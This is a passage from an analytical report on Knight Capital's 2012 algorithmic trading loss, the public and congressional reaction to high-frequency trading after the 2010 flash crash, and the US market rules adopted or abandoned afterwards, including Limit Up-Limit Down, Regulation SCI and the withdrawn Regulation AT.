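It lost money on both because its own orders had moved the prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of trading and the price moved by more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, it did more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) found that stocks Knight bought heavily rose by about 4 percent, those it sold heavily fell by about as much, and prices took a day to return to normal. Knight had therefore bought at inflated prices and sold at depressed ones, and then had to reverse those trades as prices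 recovered. It lost about 7 percent of the combined value of the positions.

The episode also cost other investors money, though much less. The same study found that institutions' trading costs in the affected stocks stayed higher for more than a week, long after the gap between buying and selling prices had returned to normal.

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. According to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*, the final trading loss was $457.6 million, and related costs brought the total to $461.1 million.

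Knight had little chance of getting the trades cancelled. Exchanges had cancelled trades on a large scale after the flash crash, but this time the NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks and funds and cancelled trades in only six, The Trade reported. SEC chair Mary Schapiro said in a statement published by the law firm CMS (2012) that measures adopted after the flash crash had limited the damage. She cited clearer rules on which trades to cancel and circuit breakers that had halted trading in some individual stocks.

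These measures helped the market more than they helped Knight. A single-stock circuit breaker is triggered by a large price move, but much of Knight's loss came from moderate price moves on a very large number of shares. Only a limit on how much the firm could trade would have caught the problem early.

### A firm that thought it complied

The SEC already required such a limit. Its market access rule, adopted six months after the flash crash, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. Brokers had to comply with the first parts of the rule from 14 July 2011 and with the rest from 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight's failure.

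Before the first deadline, Knight's compliance department had checked whether the firm complied with the rule and concluded that it did. The SEC found that the reviewers had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The reviewers had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

This omission was serious because most of Knight's checks came before the router. A customer's order passed through several of them, and then the router turned it into child orders that went straight to the market. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight did limit an order's price to within 9.5 percent of the best quote at the time the parent order arrived, but the limit didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, such as the 212. A price limit also can't catch an order that the router repeats thousands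 of times at a normal price.

The rule also required a written description of the firm's controls, which Knight still had not completed in the summer of 2012. The chief executive had to certify each year that the firm complied, but in March 2012 Thomas Joyce certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that Joyce had not noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and they too believed that the firm complied.

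Knight knew how to build safeguards but had not applied them to the router. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit a loss limit, and other groups had written procedures for installing software. Knight seems to have made an honest mistake, which is harder for a regulator to deal with than bad faith. The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", so each broker must first judge its own controls, and a broker that only checks whether its existing controls work can fail to notice that others are missing.

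### The $7.5 million warning

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million to a similar failure ten months earlier. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data to practise recovering from a disaster. When trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to set the prices it quoted.

Knight responded by limiting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. These were reasonable repairs, and the second was an automatic stop, but all three addressed only one kind of failure in one system. The SEC found that Knight "reacted to the events narrowly" and had never considered whether it could block erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them.

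The written description of Knight's controls supports this finding. A revised draft from January 2012 still left out the desk responsible for the October 2011 loss, and Knight didn't add it until July.

Leftover test data caused one failure and leftover code caused the other, but in both cases an automated system kept trading on a false basis and nothing checked whether its orders made sense before they reached the market. Such a check would not have needed to anticipate either cause.

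The evidence that Knight habitually made narrow fixes is weaker than the SEC's wording suggests. The order refers to several earlier events but describes only the October one, and briefly mentions other erroneous trades by the same desk. The SEC was also judging the October repairs after a much larger disaster had shown what they missed. Still, in the October case Knight failed to learn in a different way from the one Vaughan found at NASA. The shuttle engineers came to accept the damage they saw, whereas Knight treated its loss as unacceptable and fixed the cause, but then regarded the matter as closed.

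People who have studied the August failure disagree about which of Knight's mistakes mattered most. The commentary *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* calls the missing retest in 2005 the biggest failure and the lack of a second technician in 2012 perhaps the least serious. The SEC noted that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. Both can be right, because any one of several checks would have been enough that day. A second technician catches installation errors and a retest catches broken code, but comparing the router's output with its input would catch almost any fault that produces too many orders. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, recommended this broader approach when the SEC (2013) announced the case, saying brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would then limit the harm.

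### Rescue, merger and penalty

The loss used up much of Knight's capital, and customers and trading partners began to pull back. Knight Capital Group (2012) described a "liquidity crisis" that would have threatened its ability to keep operating. On 6 August, five days after the failure, six investor groups put in $400 million in exchange for preferred shares. They could convert these into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, which would give them about 73 percent of the company. NYSE rules normally require a shareholder vote on such a deal. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 8-K* (2012), a board committee used an exception for firms in danger because waiting would have seriously jeopardized the company.

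The investors included TD Ameritrade, an online broker that sent Knight its customers' orders, and Getco, a high-frequency trading firm. Getco also filled in for Knight as official market maker in about 680 NYSE securities for a week, until Knight resumed the role on 13 August (Hedgeweek's *Knight Capital to resume NYSE and NYSE MKT designated market maker responsibilities* (2012)).

Some customers stayed away for longer. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that Knight's volume was down in August beyond the first few days, though trading was slow across the market that month. Joyce later told a conference that volumes had largely recovered, according to elEconomista. But Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2012, said that the firm had lost some clients and that orders might not return to historical levels. Knight made a pre-tax loss of $536.7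 million that year, after a profit of $187.1 million in 2011. On 1 July 2013 it combined with Getco to form KCG Holdings.

In October 2013, the SEC charged Knight in its first case under the market access rule. Knight agreed to a censure and a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost from the failure. The fine probably added little to the incentive to be careful. Knight already had reason to avoid ruin, but it hadn't examined the router because nobody at the firm knew it posed that risk.

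The other main term of the settlement addressed that ignorance more directly by requiring Knight to hire an independent consultant. The consultant would review how Knight developed and installed software, how its routers and capital limits worked, and how it would respond to an incident. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval, and if the two disagreed on a recommendation, Knight had to accept it. Within about six months of the changes being certified, the consultant would return to check that they were working. These requirements went far beyond fixing Power Peg, but Knight had already begun looking more widely before the order, bringing in IBM to review its software development in August 2012.

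Clearfield and colleagues doubt that orders like this make the industry safer. They expect firms to study the details of an order to avoid punishment instead of thinking about the safety of their systems as a whole. Other brokers might search their servers for unused code, for example, and miss a different fault. Clearfield and colleagues prefer commercial aviation's approach, where staff can report their own unintentional errors without being punished and an independent board investigates accidents. Shared reports would probably have helped other brokers more than Knight, which already knew about its own October 2011 loss and still learned too little from it.

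An independent investigation could also have examined the SEC's part in the accident. The SEC approved the NYSE's program on 3 July 2012, only four weeks before the program began. On the day of the failure, the exchange also issued three other changes to its trading rules (Gandel, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, 2012). The SEC's order gives the approval date in a footnote but does not discuss whether the short schedule contributed to the mistake.

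## Did the failures turn people against automated trading?

Customers who left Knight Capital in August 2012 still relied on automated trading, because competing brokers used software too. The flash crash and the failures after it made many US investors more suspicious of the stock market, and a few politicians campaigned against high-frequency traders. But Congress imposed few restrictions, and most investors kept their money in shares.

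### A cautious Senate and one persistent critic

On 20 May 2010, two weeks after the flash crash, a Senate subcommittee questioned the heads of the SEC and the CFTC. The Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), shows that the senators were worried but in no hurry to act. Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether the crash was a warning of a crisis caused by "technology run amok". Jim Bunning, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was glad that everyone had "resisted the temptation to make sweeping changes" before they understood what had happened.

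Bunning had worked in the market for 31 years and thought a market maker should have to keep trading unless it was bankrupt, so he was not defending HFT firms. He objected most strongly to the exchanges' decision to cancel almost 21,000 trades, which he called a bailout of sellers who had chosen to sell at any price.

Neither regulator considered giving up automation. Gary Gensler of the CFTC told the senators, "We can't stop technology." Mary Schapiro of the SEC said "we can't unplug the machines" and offered circuit breakers as a way to give people time to step in.

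The most persistent critic in Congress was Ted Kaufman, a Democrat from Delaware. He had written to Schapiro about the stock market's structure in 2009, before the crash, and had then given seven Senate speeches on the subject. Kaufman (2010), in *Senator Kaufman’s Final Speech on Market Structure 9/28/10*, called 6 May a "near-disaster" and described the market as a "wild west". Yet he said that fast trading algorithms were in themselves "neither good nor bad", and he asked for supervision rather than a ban. He wanted HFT firms to label their trades and regulators to build a complete record of orders, so that outside researchers could find out whether long-term investors were losing money.

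He kept pushing for action after he left the Senate. In May 2015, he and Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, asked Congress to create an independent commission to investigate the flash crash, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Former Senator Calls on Congress to Investigate ‘Flash Crash’* (2015). Congress did not create one.

### Did investors leave?

Investors withdrew money from share funds after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. InvestmentNews' *Bond stampede turning mutual fund world on its head* reports that they put $13.2 billion into these funds in April and took out $12.3 billion in the week after the crash. Schapiro (2010), in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, said that September that money had flowed out every week since the crash. Financial Planning's *Flash Crash Fueling Equity Fund Withdrawals* put total withdrawals over four months at more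 than $50 billion.

The outflow began years before the flash crash, so it is weak evidence that investors were reacting to automated trading. The *2011 Investment Company Fact Book* (2011), from the fund industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute, shows that investors withdrew $335 billion from funds holding US shares over the four years to 2010. They withdrew $200 billion in 2007 and 2008 combined, $39 billion in 2009 and $96 billion in 2010, so the year of the flash crash was about average for the period. The 2010 outflow was still unusual, because US share prices rose by more than 15 percent that year and rising prices normally attract money. The institute attributed the withdrawals to an ageing population and to the two severe bear markets households had lived through in a decade. Schapiro also accepted that investors might have had several reasons for leaving.

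Another of the institute's surveys helps separate the effects of the flash crash from those of the 2008 financial crisis. Each May, the institute asked households that owned funds whether they would take above-average or substantial risks for financial gain. *Mutual Fund Shareholders Remain Cautious But Steady Since the Financial Crisis* (Investment Company Institute, 2011) reports that the share who would fell from 36 percent in 2008 to about 29 percent in 2009, and stayed there in 2010 and 2011. The whole decline came before the flash crash. The question was about willingness to take risks, not trust in exchanges, so the survey could have missed a smaller loss of trust.

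Option prices also suggest that the shock was short-lived. Options cost more when investors expect bigger price swings, and *The Flash Crash: An Examination of Shareholder Wealth and Market Quality* used their prices to show that uncertainty stayed high for several days after the crash. The Greek debt crisis was also unsettling investors at the time, so even this may overstate the crash's effect.

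Opinion polls from the summer of 2010 seem to contradict each other. In late June, trust in the financial system was at its highest since the Financial Trust Index began in 2008, and trust in the stock market had risen too (Kellogg School of Management's *Financial Trust Index reaches all-time high at 26 percent*, 2010). In July, the Center for Audit Quality's *The Main Street Investor Survey* (2010) found that 68 percent of investors had at least some confidence in US markets, down from 73 percent a year earlier and 84 percent in 2007. By early September, 61 percent of investors in an AP-CNBC poll said recent volatility had made them less confident about trading individual shares (CBS News' *CNBC Poll*).

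The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. The AP-CNBC poll asked about volatility, and most people agreed that it bothered them. The Center for Audit Quality asked investors who lacked confidence to give their own reasons, and only 10 percent mentioned volatility, down from 14 percent in 2009. Far more named government spending or the recession. It seems that many people disliked volatility when a pollster brought it up but had bigger worries. Investors who buy and hold shares can also ignore a 20-minute crash, and 78 percent of people in the AP-CNBC poll said buying and holding was the best way to make money from shares (Financial Planning's *61% of Investors Wary of Individual Stocks*).

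Professional investors had a stronger reaction. In October 2009 the research firm TABB Group told the Senate that 83 percent of the institutional investors it had interviewed thought HFT's effect was positive or neutral (Sussman (2009)). After the flash crash, only 12 percent of market professionals in a TABB survey had "very high" confidence in the market's structure. The figure fell to 5 percent after technical faults disrupted Facebook's first share sale in 2012, according to Fortune's *Pros lose confidence in the market* (2012). The article links the decline to HFT and technical glitches, but also notes that the S&P 500 had risen 11 percent that year.

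### What happened to the proposals

Senator Tom Harkin and Representatives Peter DeFazio and Keith Ellison each introduced a bill to tax financial transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). Even at a very low rate, such a tax would have hurt HFT firms most, because they earn so little on each share. Advanced Trading, citing the broker Rosenblatt Securities, put their average profit in 2012 at about a twentieth of a cent per share. On a $30 share, a tax of 0.01 percent is 0.3 cents, or six times that profit. Firms would have had to widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or give up many of their trades. Congress passed none of the bills, but some European governments adopted such taxes.

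Fees on cancelled orders had more official support. Many HFT firms cancelled at least 90 percent of their orders, which burdened everyone else's systems and could mislead other traders. In February 2011 an advisory committee to the SEC and CFTC issued the 14 recommendations that Leinweber described as a possible step in the right direction. One was to explore a uniform fee on traders who cancel unusually often. But a market maker has to cancel its old quotes whenever the price moves, so a fee aimed at manipulators would also make honest quoting more expensive. The SEC never imposed such a fee across the market.

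Schapiro also suggested a minimum time that orders must stay open. David Lauer, a former high-frequency trader, later proposed 50 milliseconds in testimony reported in Markets Media's *HFT on Hot Seat*. Such a rule would give other traders a better chance of reaching an offer before it was withdrawn. It would have made almost no difference on 6 May 2010, because bids disappeared over many minutes and the rule would have kept each one open for only an extra twentieth of a second. The SEC did not adopt this rule either.

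The proposal that most directly addressed the flash crash was to make HFT firms support the market in bad times. The old exchange specialists had to provide bids and were not allowed to make a price fall worse. Schapiro asked whether the firms that had replaced them should have similar duties. Two weeks later, Schapiro (2010), in *Remarks Before the Security Traders Association*, warned that badly designed obligations could "drive liquidity out of the market altogether". A firm that must buy in a crash will expect to lose money on some days and may prefer not to be a market maker.

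In May 2011 the SEC was still examining the role of high-frequency trading (HFT). Three years later SEC chair Mary Jo White announced proposals that included making unregistered HFT firms register with the agency. A bill from Representative Edward Markey would have required registration with the CFTC and a legal definition of HFT, but it did not pass. HFT is hard to restrict without a legal definition. Neither agency had defined the term by 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*.

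### "Flash Boys" and the complaint about fairness

The biggest wave of public anger came in 2014, and no crash set it off. In *Flash Boys*, published that March, the writer Michael Lewis argued that fast traders had rigged the stock market against everyone else.

Suppose a pension fund wants 10,000 shares at $20.00, and five exchanges each have 2,000 on offer. The fund's order reaches the nearest exchange a fraction of a millisecond before the others. A fast trader sees the first 2,000 shares sell, guesses that more buying is coming, and buys the other 8,000 before the fund's orders arrive. It then offers them at $20.01. The fund pays an extra $80 on a $200,000 purchase, which is trivial for one order but adds up over thousands. Critics call this front-running. Defenders reply that the trader has no duty to the fund and is reacting to a completed trade that anyone could see, and that all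 market makers adjust their prices after a large purchase.

The FBI, the SEC and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, all had investigations under way that spring. In June 2014 Schneiderman sued Barclays, accusing the bank of misleading clients about how much HFT took place on its private trading venue. Barclays settled with him and the SEC in 2016 for $70 million. The penalty was for false statements to customers, and fast trading itself remained legal.

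Lewis's heroes were the founders of IEX, a trading venue that sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without that delay. If a share's price changes elsewhere, IEX can update certain customers' orders before a fast trader can exploit the old price. The SEC approved IEX as a full exchange in June 2016, despite objections from rival exchanges.

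IEX is an automated market with a different design, and its delay would not have prevented either of the disasters described so far. The flash crash lasted for minutes, and the delay would have held up Knight's unwanted orders by only a third of a millisecond. Investors who disliked HFT could now use an exchange designed to reduce its advantage, but IEX has attracted only a few percent of US share trading.

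Concern about fairness predated the book. Before the flash crash, the SEC had already proposed banning flash orders, which let some traders see an order a moment before the rest of the market. In the AP-CNBC poll of 2010, 55 percent of investors said the market was fair only to some, and nearly 90 percent of those with less than $50,000 invested called it unfair to small investors (Crossing Wall Street's *Poll Shows Investors Distrust*). Safety mattered too, especially to professionals, and White's proposals were partly about trading that destabilizes a weak market. But the lasting complaint was that some people had faster computers than others, and the usual remedy was to make access more equal rather than reduce automation.

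### A smaller share of a bigger market

HFT grew from under 10 percent of US share trades to more than half within about a decade. Estimates of its peak vary, partly because firms define it differently. TABB Group alone published figures of 73, 70 and 61 percent for 2009. WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* cites the 61 percent figure and a later TABB estimate of 51 percent. The most recent figure, from O’Connor's *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (2025), is 45 percent for market makers and HFT firms combined.

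Multiplying these percentages by total trading roughly shows how much HFT took place. 24/7 Wall St.'s *High Frequency Trading Profits Crushed* (2013) reports Bloomberg's totals for 2009 and 2012.

| Year | HFT's estimated share | All shares traded per day | Implied HFT volume per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 61% | 9.8 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 2012 | 51% | 6.4 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 2025 (to August) | 45% | 17.1 billion | 7.7 billion |

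By these numbers, HFT firms traded more shares in 2025 than in 2009, though their share of the market had dropped by a quarter. The comparison is loose because individual investors were unusually active in 2025, and many of them bought shares priced below a dollar, which inflates any count of shares. Still, it gives no sign that automated trading was declining.

The slump around 2012 came from market conditions and competition, though at first it looks more like a backlash. Market makers earn more when prices swing, but prices had become very calm, and total trading had fallen by a third since 2009. Firms also had to keep paying for faster connections to match their rivals, as Markets Media explains, so average profit per share halved while costs rose. 24/7 Wall St. called this a "cyclical low". Competition between fast firms would produce the same fall in profits even if their customers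 were satisfied.

### Why the anger changed so little

The quick recovery in 2010 helped limit the backlash, because anyone who didn't sell during the crash had lost little by the end of the afternoon. Individual investors' stop-loss orders did trigger more than $2 billion of sales, and Schapiro estimated that the sellers could have lost over $200 million compared with the day's closing prices. That is a large sum, but small beside the $1 trillion fall that made headlines. Cancelling trades then removed the most outrageous losses. Knight bore most of the damage from its own mistake in 2012, which left few other victims to campaign for a new law.

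None of this explains why so little changed after *Flash Boys*, when the complaint was about a small cost on ordinary days. Lower trading costs are a better explanation. TABB Group (2012) told the Senate that a small investor could trade in under a second for less than $10. TABB sells research to the industry, but Schapiro, who was considering new restrictions, also reported comments that brokerage commissions had never been lower. Critics had to argue that different rules would make investors even better off, which is difficult to prove and even more difficult to campaign on.

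Kaufman blamed industry influence and complained that the SEC relied on evidence from the firms it regulated. This fits Coffee's view that a compact industry usually outlasts scattered investors. Lobbying may well have helped stop particular proposals, but it is not clear that they would have passed without it. Regulators themselves worried about driving market makers away, and no large group of voters was demanding a ban.

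The Dodd-Frank Act is a weaker explanation. It competed for attention, since the Senate was in its fourth week of debate on the bill when the subcommittee met, and the SEC soon had to write many new rules under it. The economist Simon Johnson writes in *Senator Kaufman Was Right* that Kaufman was better known for trying to shrink the largest banks. But a huge finance bill was also an ideal place to restrict HFT. The University of Delaware Library's *Flash Crash* records that Kaufman and Warner used the opportunity to propose that the SEC and CFTC report to Congress on the causes of the crash.

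By then a return to human trading was hardly practical. Software already executed nearly all orders in US shares, and the specialists who used to handle them had largely disappeared. Although Schapiro criticized HFT, she told her New York audience that nobody should try to bring back "the days of trading crowds on exchange floors".

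## Which US rules followed, and which of them lasted?

Regulators declined to ban automated trading, but they still had to make it safer. In the decade after the flash crash, the SEC and the CFTC considered the measures below. They adopted all but one, and nine are still in force, though the SEC now wants to replace the rule behind the most expensive one.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Status in December 2026 | Link to a failure |
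|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | January 2010 | November 2010 | In force | Drafted before the flash crash |
| Large-trader reporting | April 2010 | July 2011 | In force | Drafted before the flash crash |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | May 2010 | July 2012 | In force, replacement proposed | Hastened by the flash crash |
| Single-stock pauses | May 2010 | June 2010 | Replaced by Limit Up-Limit Down from 2013 | Created by the flash crash |
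| Trade-cancellation rules | June 2010 | September 2010 | In force, since amended | Rewritten because of the flash crash |
| Stub-quote ban | September 2010 | November 2010 | In force | Created by the flash crash |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | April 2011 | May 2012 | Permanent since 2019 | Created by the flash crash |
| Revised market-wide circuit breakers | September 2011 | May 2012 | Permanent since 2022 | Rewritten because of the flash crash |
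| Regulation SCI | March 2013 | November 2014 | In force, extension to brokers withdrawn in 2025 | Hastened by failures in 2012 |
| Regulation AT | December 2015 | Never | Withdrawn in 2020 | Followed the flash crash and Knight Capital |
| Electronic trading risk principles | June 2020 | December 2020 | In force | Replaced Regulation AT |

### Proposals from before the crash

Mary Schapiro testified on 20 May 2010 that the SEC had proposed the market access rule in January and large-trader reporting in April, according to the Senate Banking Committee's transcript, so the crash did not prompt either proposal.

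The SEC wrote the market access rule because it was worried about "unfiltered" access, in which brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks. Schapiro said such orders could result from a computer malfunction or human error, or exceed what the customer could pay for. None of these problems is known to have contributed to the flash crash. The fund company intended its sale, which was of futures, and the SEC's rule does not cover futures. The rule fits Knight Capital's failure much better, although the SEC wrote it two years earlier.

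Large-trader reporting helps the SEC find out who was behind a burst of trading. Anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million of shares in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million of shares in a month, must register with the agency. The SEC gives each trader an identification number to pass on to their brokers. Congress had authorized such a system in 1990, after the 1987 crash, and the SEC had proposed versions in the 1990s but adopted none of them.

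Schapiro said the crash added "greater urgency" to proposals like these, and there is some evidence that it did. The SEC adopted the market access rule within six months of the crash and large-trader reporting within fifteen. It never adopted its pending ban on flash orders, which was about fairness and had little to do with accidents. But these are only a few proposals, and the SEC might have adopted the first two anyway.

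The Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders across the US stock and options markets, was at a slightly earlier stage. Schapiro told the senators that the SEC would consider a proposal for it the following week. The SEC's staff could hardly have designed such a system in the three weeks since the crash, but the crash gave them a strong argument for it. They were working through more than 17 million trades from a single hour, using records from many sources, and needed almost five months to finish their main report.

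### Rules written within weeks

The single-stock pauses were new. On the Monday after the crash, Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges and of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body. The exchanges filed proposals the next week, and the SEC (2010) approved them on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. The pauses stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

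This was very fast for a US financial rule. Exchanges draft their own trading rules and the SEC approves them, which is usually quicker than the SEC writing a rule itself. The exchanges also proposed the pauses as a pilot that would expire on 10 December unless renewed, so nobody had to accept a permanent rule before seeing how it worked.

The first version covered only the shares in the S&P 500 and left out ETFs, which had suffered most. Richard Ketchum of FINRA and Larry Leibowitz of the New York Stock Exchange told the senators that adding ETFs was imperative. On 10 September the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to certain ETFs and to the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US companies.

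That day the agency also approved clearer rules for cancelling trades. On 6 May, officials had picked the 60 percent threshold after the market closed, and Eric Noll of Nasdaq admitted to the senators that they had chosen it "somewhat more arbitrarily" than they would have liked. Cancelling trades can also harm people who behaved well. Someone who bought during the crash took a risk, and might already have sold the shares before learning that the purchase had been cancelled.

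The new rules specified in advance which trades exchanges would cancel. In an event affecting more than 20 stocks, for example, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30 percent away from a reference price. Under this rule, they would also have cancelled the half-price sales they let stand on 6 May. Traders gained certainty, but Jim Bunning's complaint about bailing out careless sellers applied even more strongly.

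In November the SEC approved the ban on stub quotes, the absurd prices, such as a bid of one cent, that market makers had used to satisfy their duty to quote. For most large shares, during most of the day, market makers now had to quote within 8 percent of the best price in the market. If the best bid for a share was $40, a market maker had to bid at least $36.80. But the bid could be for as few as 100 shares, so the ban didn't make market makers buy much in a crash.

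A more radical idea was not adopted. Leibowitz suggested discussing whether stock exchanges should accept sell orders with no price limit, and Terrence Duffy of CME Group said that his futures exchange already required a limit on every order. A similar requirement for shares would have prevented the one-cent trades, but investors who needed to sell quickly would have had to choose a limit and risk not selling.

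The SEC approved the first pauses and the cancellation rules before its staff published their explanation of the crash. When the main report came out on 1 October, Schapiro and Gensler (2010) said in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that it "reaffirms the importance" of steps they had already taken.

### What the advisory committee wanted next

The two agencies had also asked a joint committee of outside experts what to do. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the committee's 14 recommendations to 18 February 2011. They included extending the trading pauses to nearly all shares, adding a system of price limits, and making the market-wide circuit breakers easier to trigger and their halts shorter. The committee also recommended tests of brokers' controls and stricter oversight of firms that use trading algorithms in the futures markets. It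 urged the SEC to build the audit trail quickly, while paying attention to its cost.

The committee's other recommendations dealt with incentives. Besides the fee on excessive cancellations, it wanted the SEC to consider rewarding market makers who keep quoting in bad times, and to look again at brokers who fill customers' orders privately instead of sending them to an exchange. These changes would have affected who earned money from trading. The agencies adopted the recommendations on brakes within about 15 months, but they adopted no comparable market-wide rule based on the incentive proposals.

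### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The single-stock pauses began only after a trade at a bad price, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in an otherwise healthy share. Limit Up-Limit Down, which replaced them, prevents trades outside a price band. Retirement Income Journal describes the version the SEC approved in 2012, which set the band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5 percent either way for heavily traded shares and wider for most others.

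Suppose the average price, called the reference price, is $50. No exchange may then execute a trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. An investor sends a large sell order, which uses up all the bids down to $47.50 and still has 20,000 shares left. The next bid, $47.20, is outside the band, so the 20,000 shares stay on offer at $47.50.

The share is now in a limit state, which can last for up to 15 seconds. Trading continues, but only within the band. The limit state ends if, within that time, buyers take all 20,000 shares at $47.50 or the seller cancels the rest. If any of the shares are still for sale after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the company stops trading in the stock everywhere for five minutes. Investors can send new orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarts trading with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

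The 15 seconds allow fast traders to correct a brief shortage of buyers, and the five minutes give people a chance to decide whether the price makes sense. Under these rules, Accenture's shares could not have fallen to a cent in seconds. The invented $10 share from the first section could not have reached $8 either, because its last 2,000 shares would have stayed for sale at $9.50.

The band moves with the price, so it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that falls steadily by 4 percent every five minutes can stay inside the band and still lose more than a fifth of its value in half an hour.

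The market-wide circuit breakers respond to the size of an index's fall from its previous day's close. SEC staff asked the exchanges to revisit them in 2010 because, as the SEC told investors, their threshold was "rarely triggered". The old rule's first level, a 10 percent fall in the Dow, also stopped applying after 2:30 p.m., so even a fall that large would not have halted trading on 6 May. The revised rule uses the broader S&P 500 and pauses trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 percent and again after 13 percent, if the fall happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The S&P 500 was down more than 8 percent at its low on 6 May, so the new first level would have stopped trading.

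Both systems started in April 2013 as one-year pilots. The exchanges kept renewing and adjusting them until the SEC made Limit Up-Limit Down permanent in 2019 and the market-wide system permanent in 2022, after its first real use in March 2020.

### Regulation SCI and the brokers it left out

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) covers the computer systems that run the markets. It applies to exchanges, clearing agencies (which make sure buyers and sellers get what they are owed) and the largest private trading venues. These organizations must test their systems, plan for disasters, review their controls every year and promptly report serious faults to the SEC.

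The SEC had asked exchanges to do much of this voluntarily since 1989. Technical faults disrupted Facebook's first share sale in May 2012, and Knight's router failed that August. The SEC held a public discussion on market technology in October, proposed the binding rule in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014. The failures seem to have hastened the rule, though its content was largely familiar.

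Knight's failure helped bring about Regulation SCI, but the rule did not apply to brokers like Knight. In March 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, about 17 firms by its estimate. One test was whether a broker accounted for at least 10 percent of trading in certain markets, such as listed stocks. Knight had roughly that share in 2012. Brokers objected that the market access rule and other requirements already covered much of what the proposal would require. That is partly true, but the market access rule governs the orders a broker sends, while Regulation SCI also covers how a firm develops, tests and changes its software, which is where Knight's trouble began.

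The SEC withdrew the proposed extension in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals from its previous leadership. The original rule still applies to exchanges.

### How Regulation AT failed

The CFTC tried to write a more ambitious rule for the futures markets. In 2013 it asked for comments on the risks of automated trading, and two years later it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). WatersTechnology's *Reg AT* traces the effort to the flash crash, Knight Capital and later technical failures.

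The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) describes the plan's three main parts. First, the trading firm, its broker and the exchange would each have to apply pre-trade controls to an order. If the firm's limit on order size failed, the broker's or the exchange's might still catch the mistake. Second, some firms that traded only with their own money would have to register with the CFTC. They had not needed to before, because they held no customers' funds and handled no customers' orders. Third, these firms would have to keep their source code, the written instructions that make up their software, and give it to the CFTC on request without a subpoena.

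The source code provision caused the most anger. A trading firm's code contains its strategy, and a rival who got a copy could imitate the strategy or trade against it. Firms doubted that a government agency could keep the code safe. They also wanted regulators to have to get a subpoena, a formal legal demand that firms could challenge. But regulators can inspect many of a firm's trading records without a subpoena, and when software makes the decisions, the code may be the best record of why the firm placed an order.

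The CFTC was fighting hardest over access to source code, one of the parts of its plan that mattered least for safety. Such access would probably have done little to prevent accidents. To foresee Knight's failure, an inspector would have had to spot both the misplaced counter and the one server that still held the old code. Source code is more useful after a failure, when investigators know what to look for and have time to obtain a subpoena.

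The first proposal drew 54 comment letters from exchanges, trade associations, public interest groups and others. Commenters objected to all three parts of the plan, and many disliked having one detailed set of controls for every kind of firm. In June 2016 the CFTC held a public discussion and invited more comments. It received another 19 letters, all expressing concern.

The CFTC softened its plan that November. It reduced the three layers of controls to two, limited registration to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average, and required the commissioners to approve any request for source code, though it still did not require a subpoena. In the 27 letters that followed, commenters complained that the controls were too detailed, might duplicate each other and would cost more than they were worth. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had opposed the revised plan largely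 because of the source code provision, became head of the agency in 2017. According to JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, nothing more happened on the subject until June 2020.

On 25 June 2020 the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT, its proposed rules for automated trading. It also specifically rejected requiring automated trading firms to register, letting regulators see their code without a subpoena, and prescribing detailed lists of controls, which made it harder for a later commission to revive those proposals.

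Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that Regulation AT had wrongly assumed that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading. He also said the regulation would have "frozen in time" a list of controls from 2015, although futures trading had since grown by more than half. That second objection is reasonable for detailed technical standards, but less so for basic safeguards. A limit on the orders a firm can send to the market would have saved Knight in 2012 and was not outdated by 2020.

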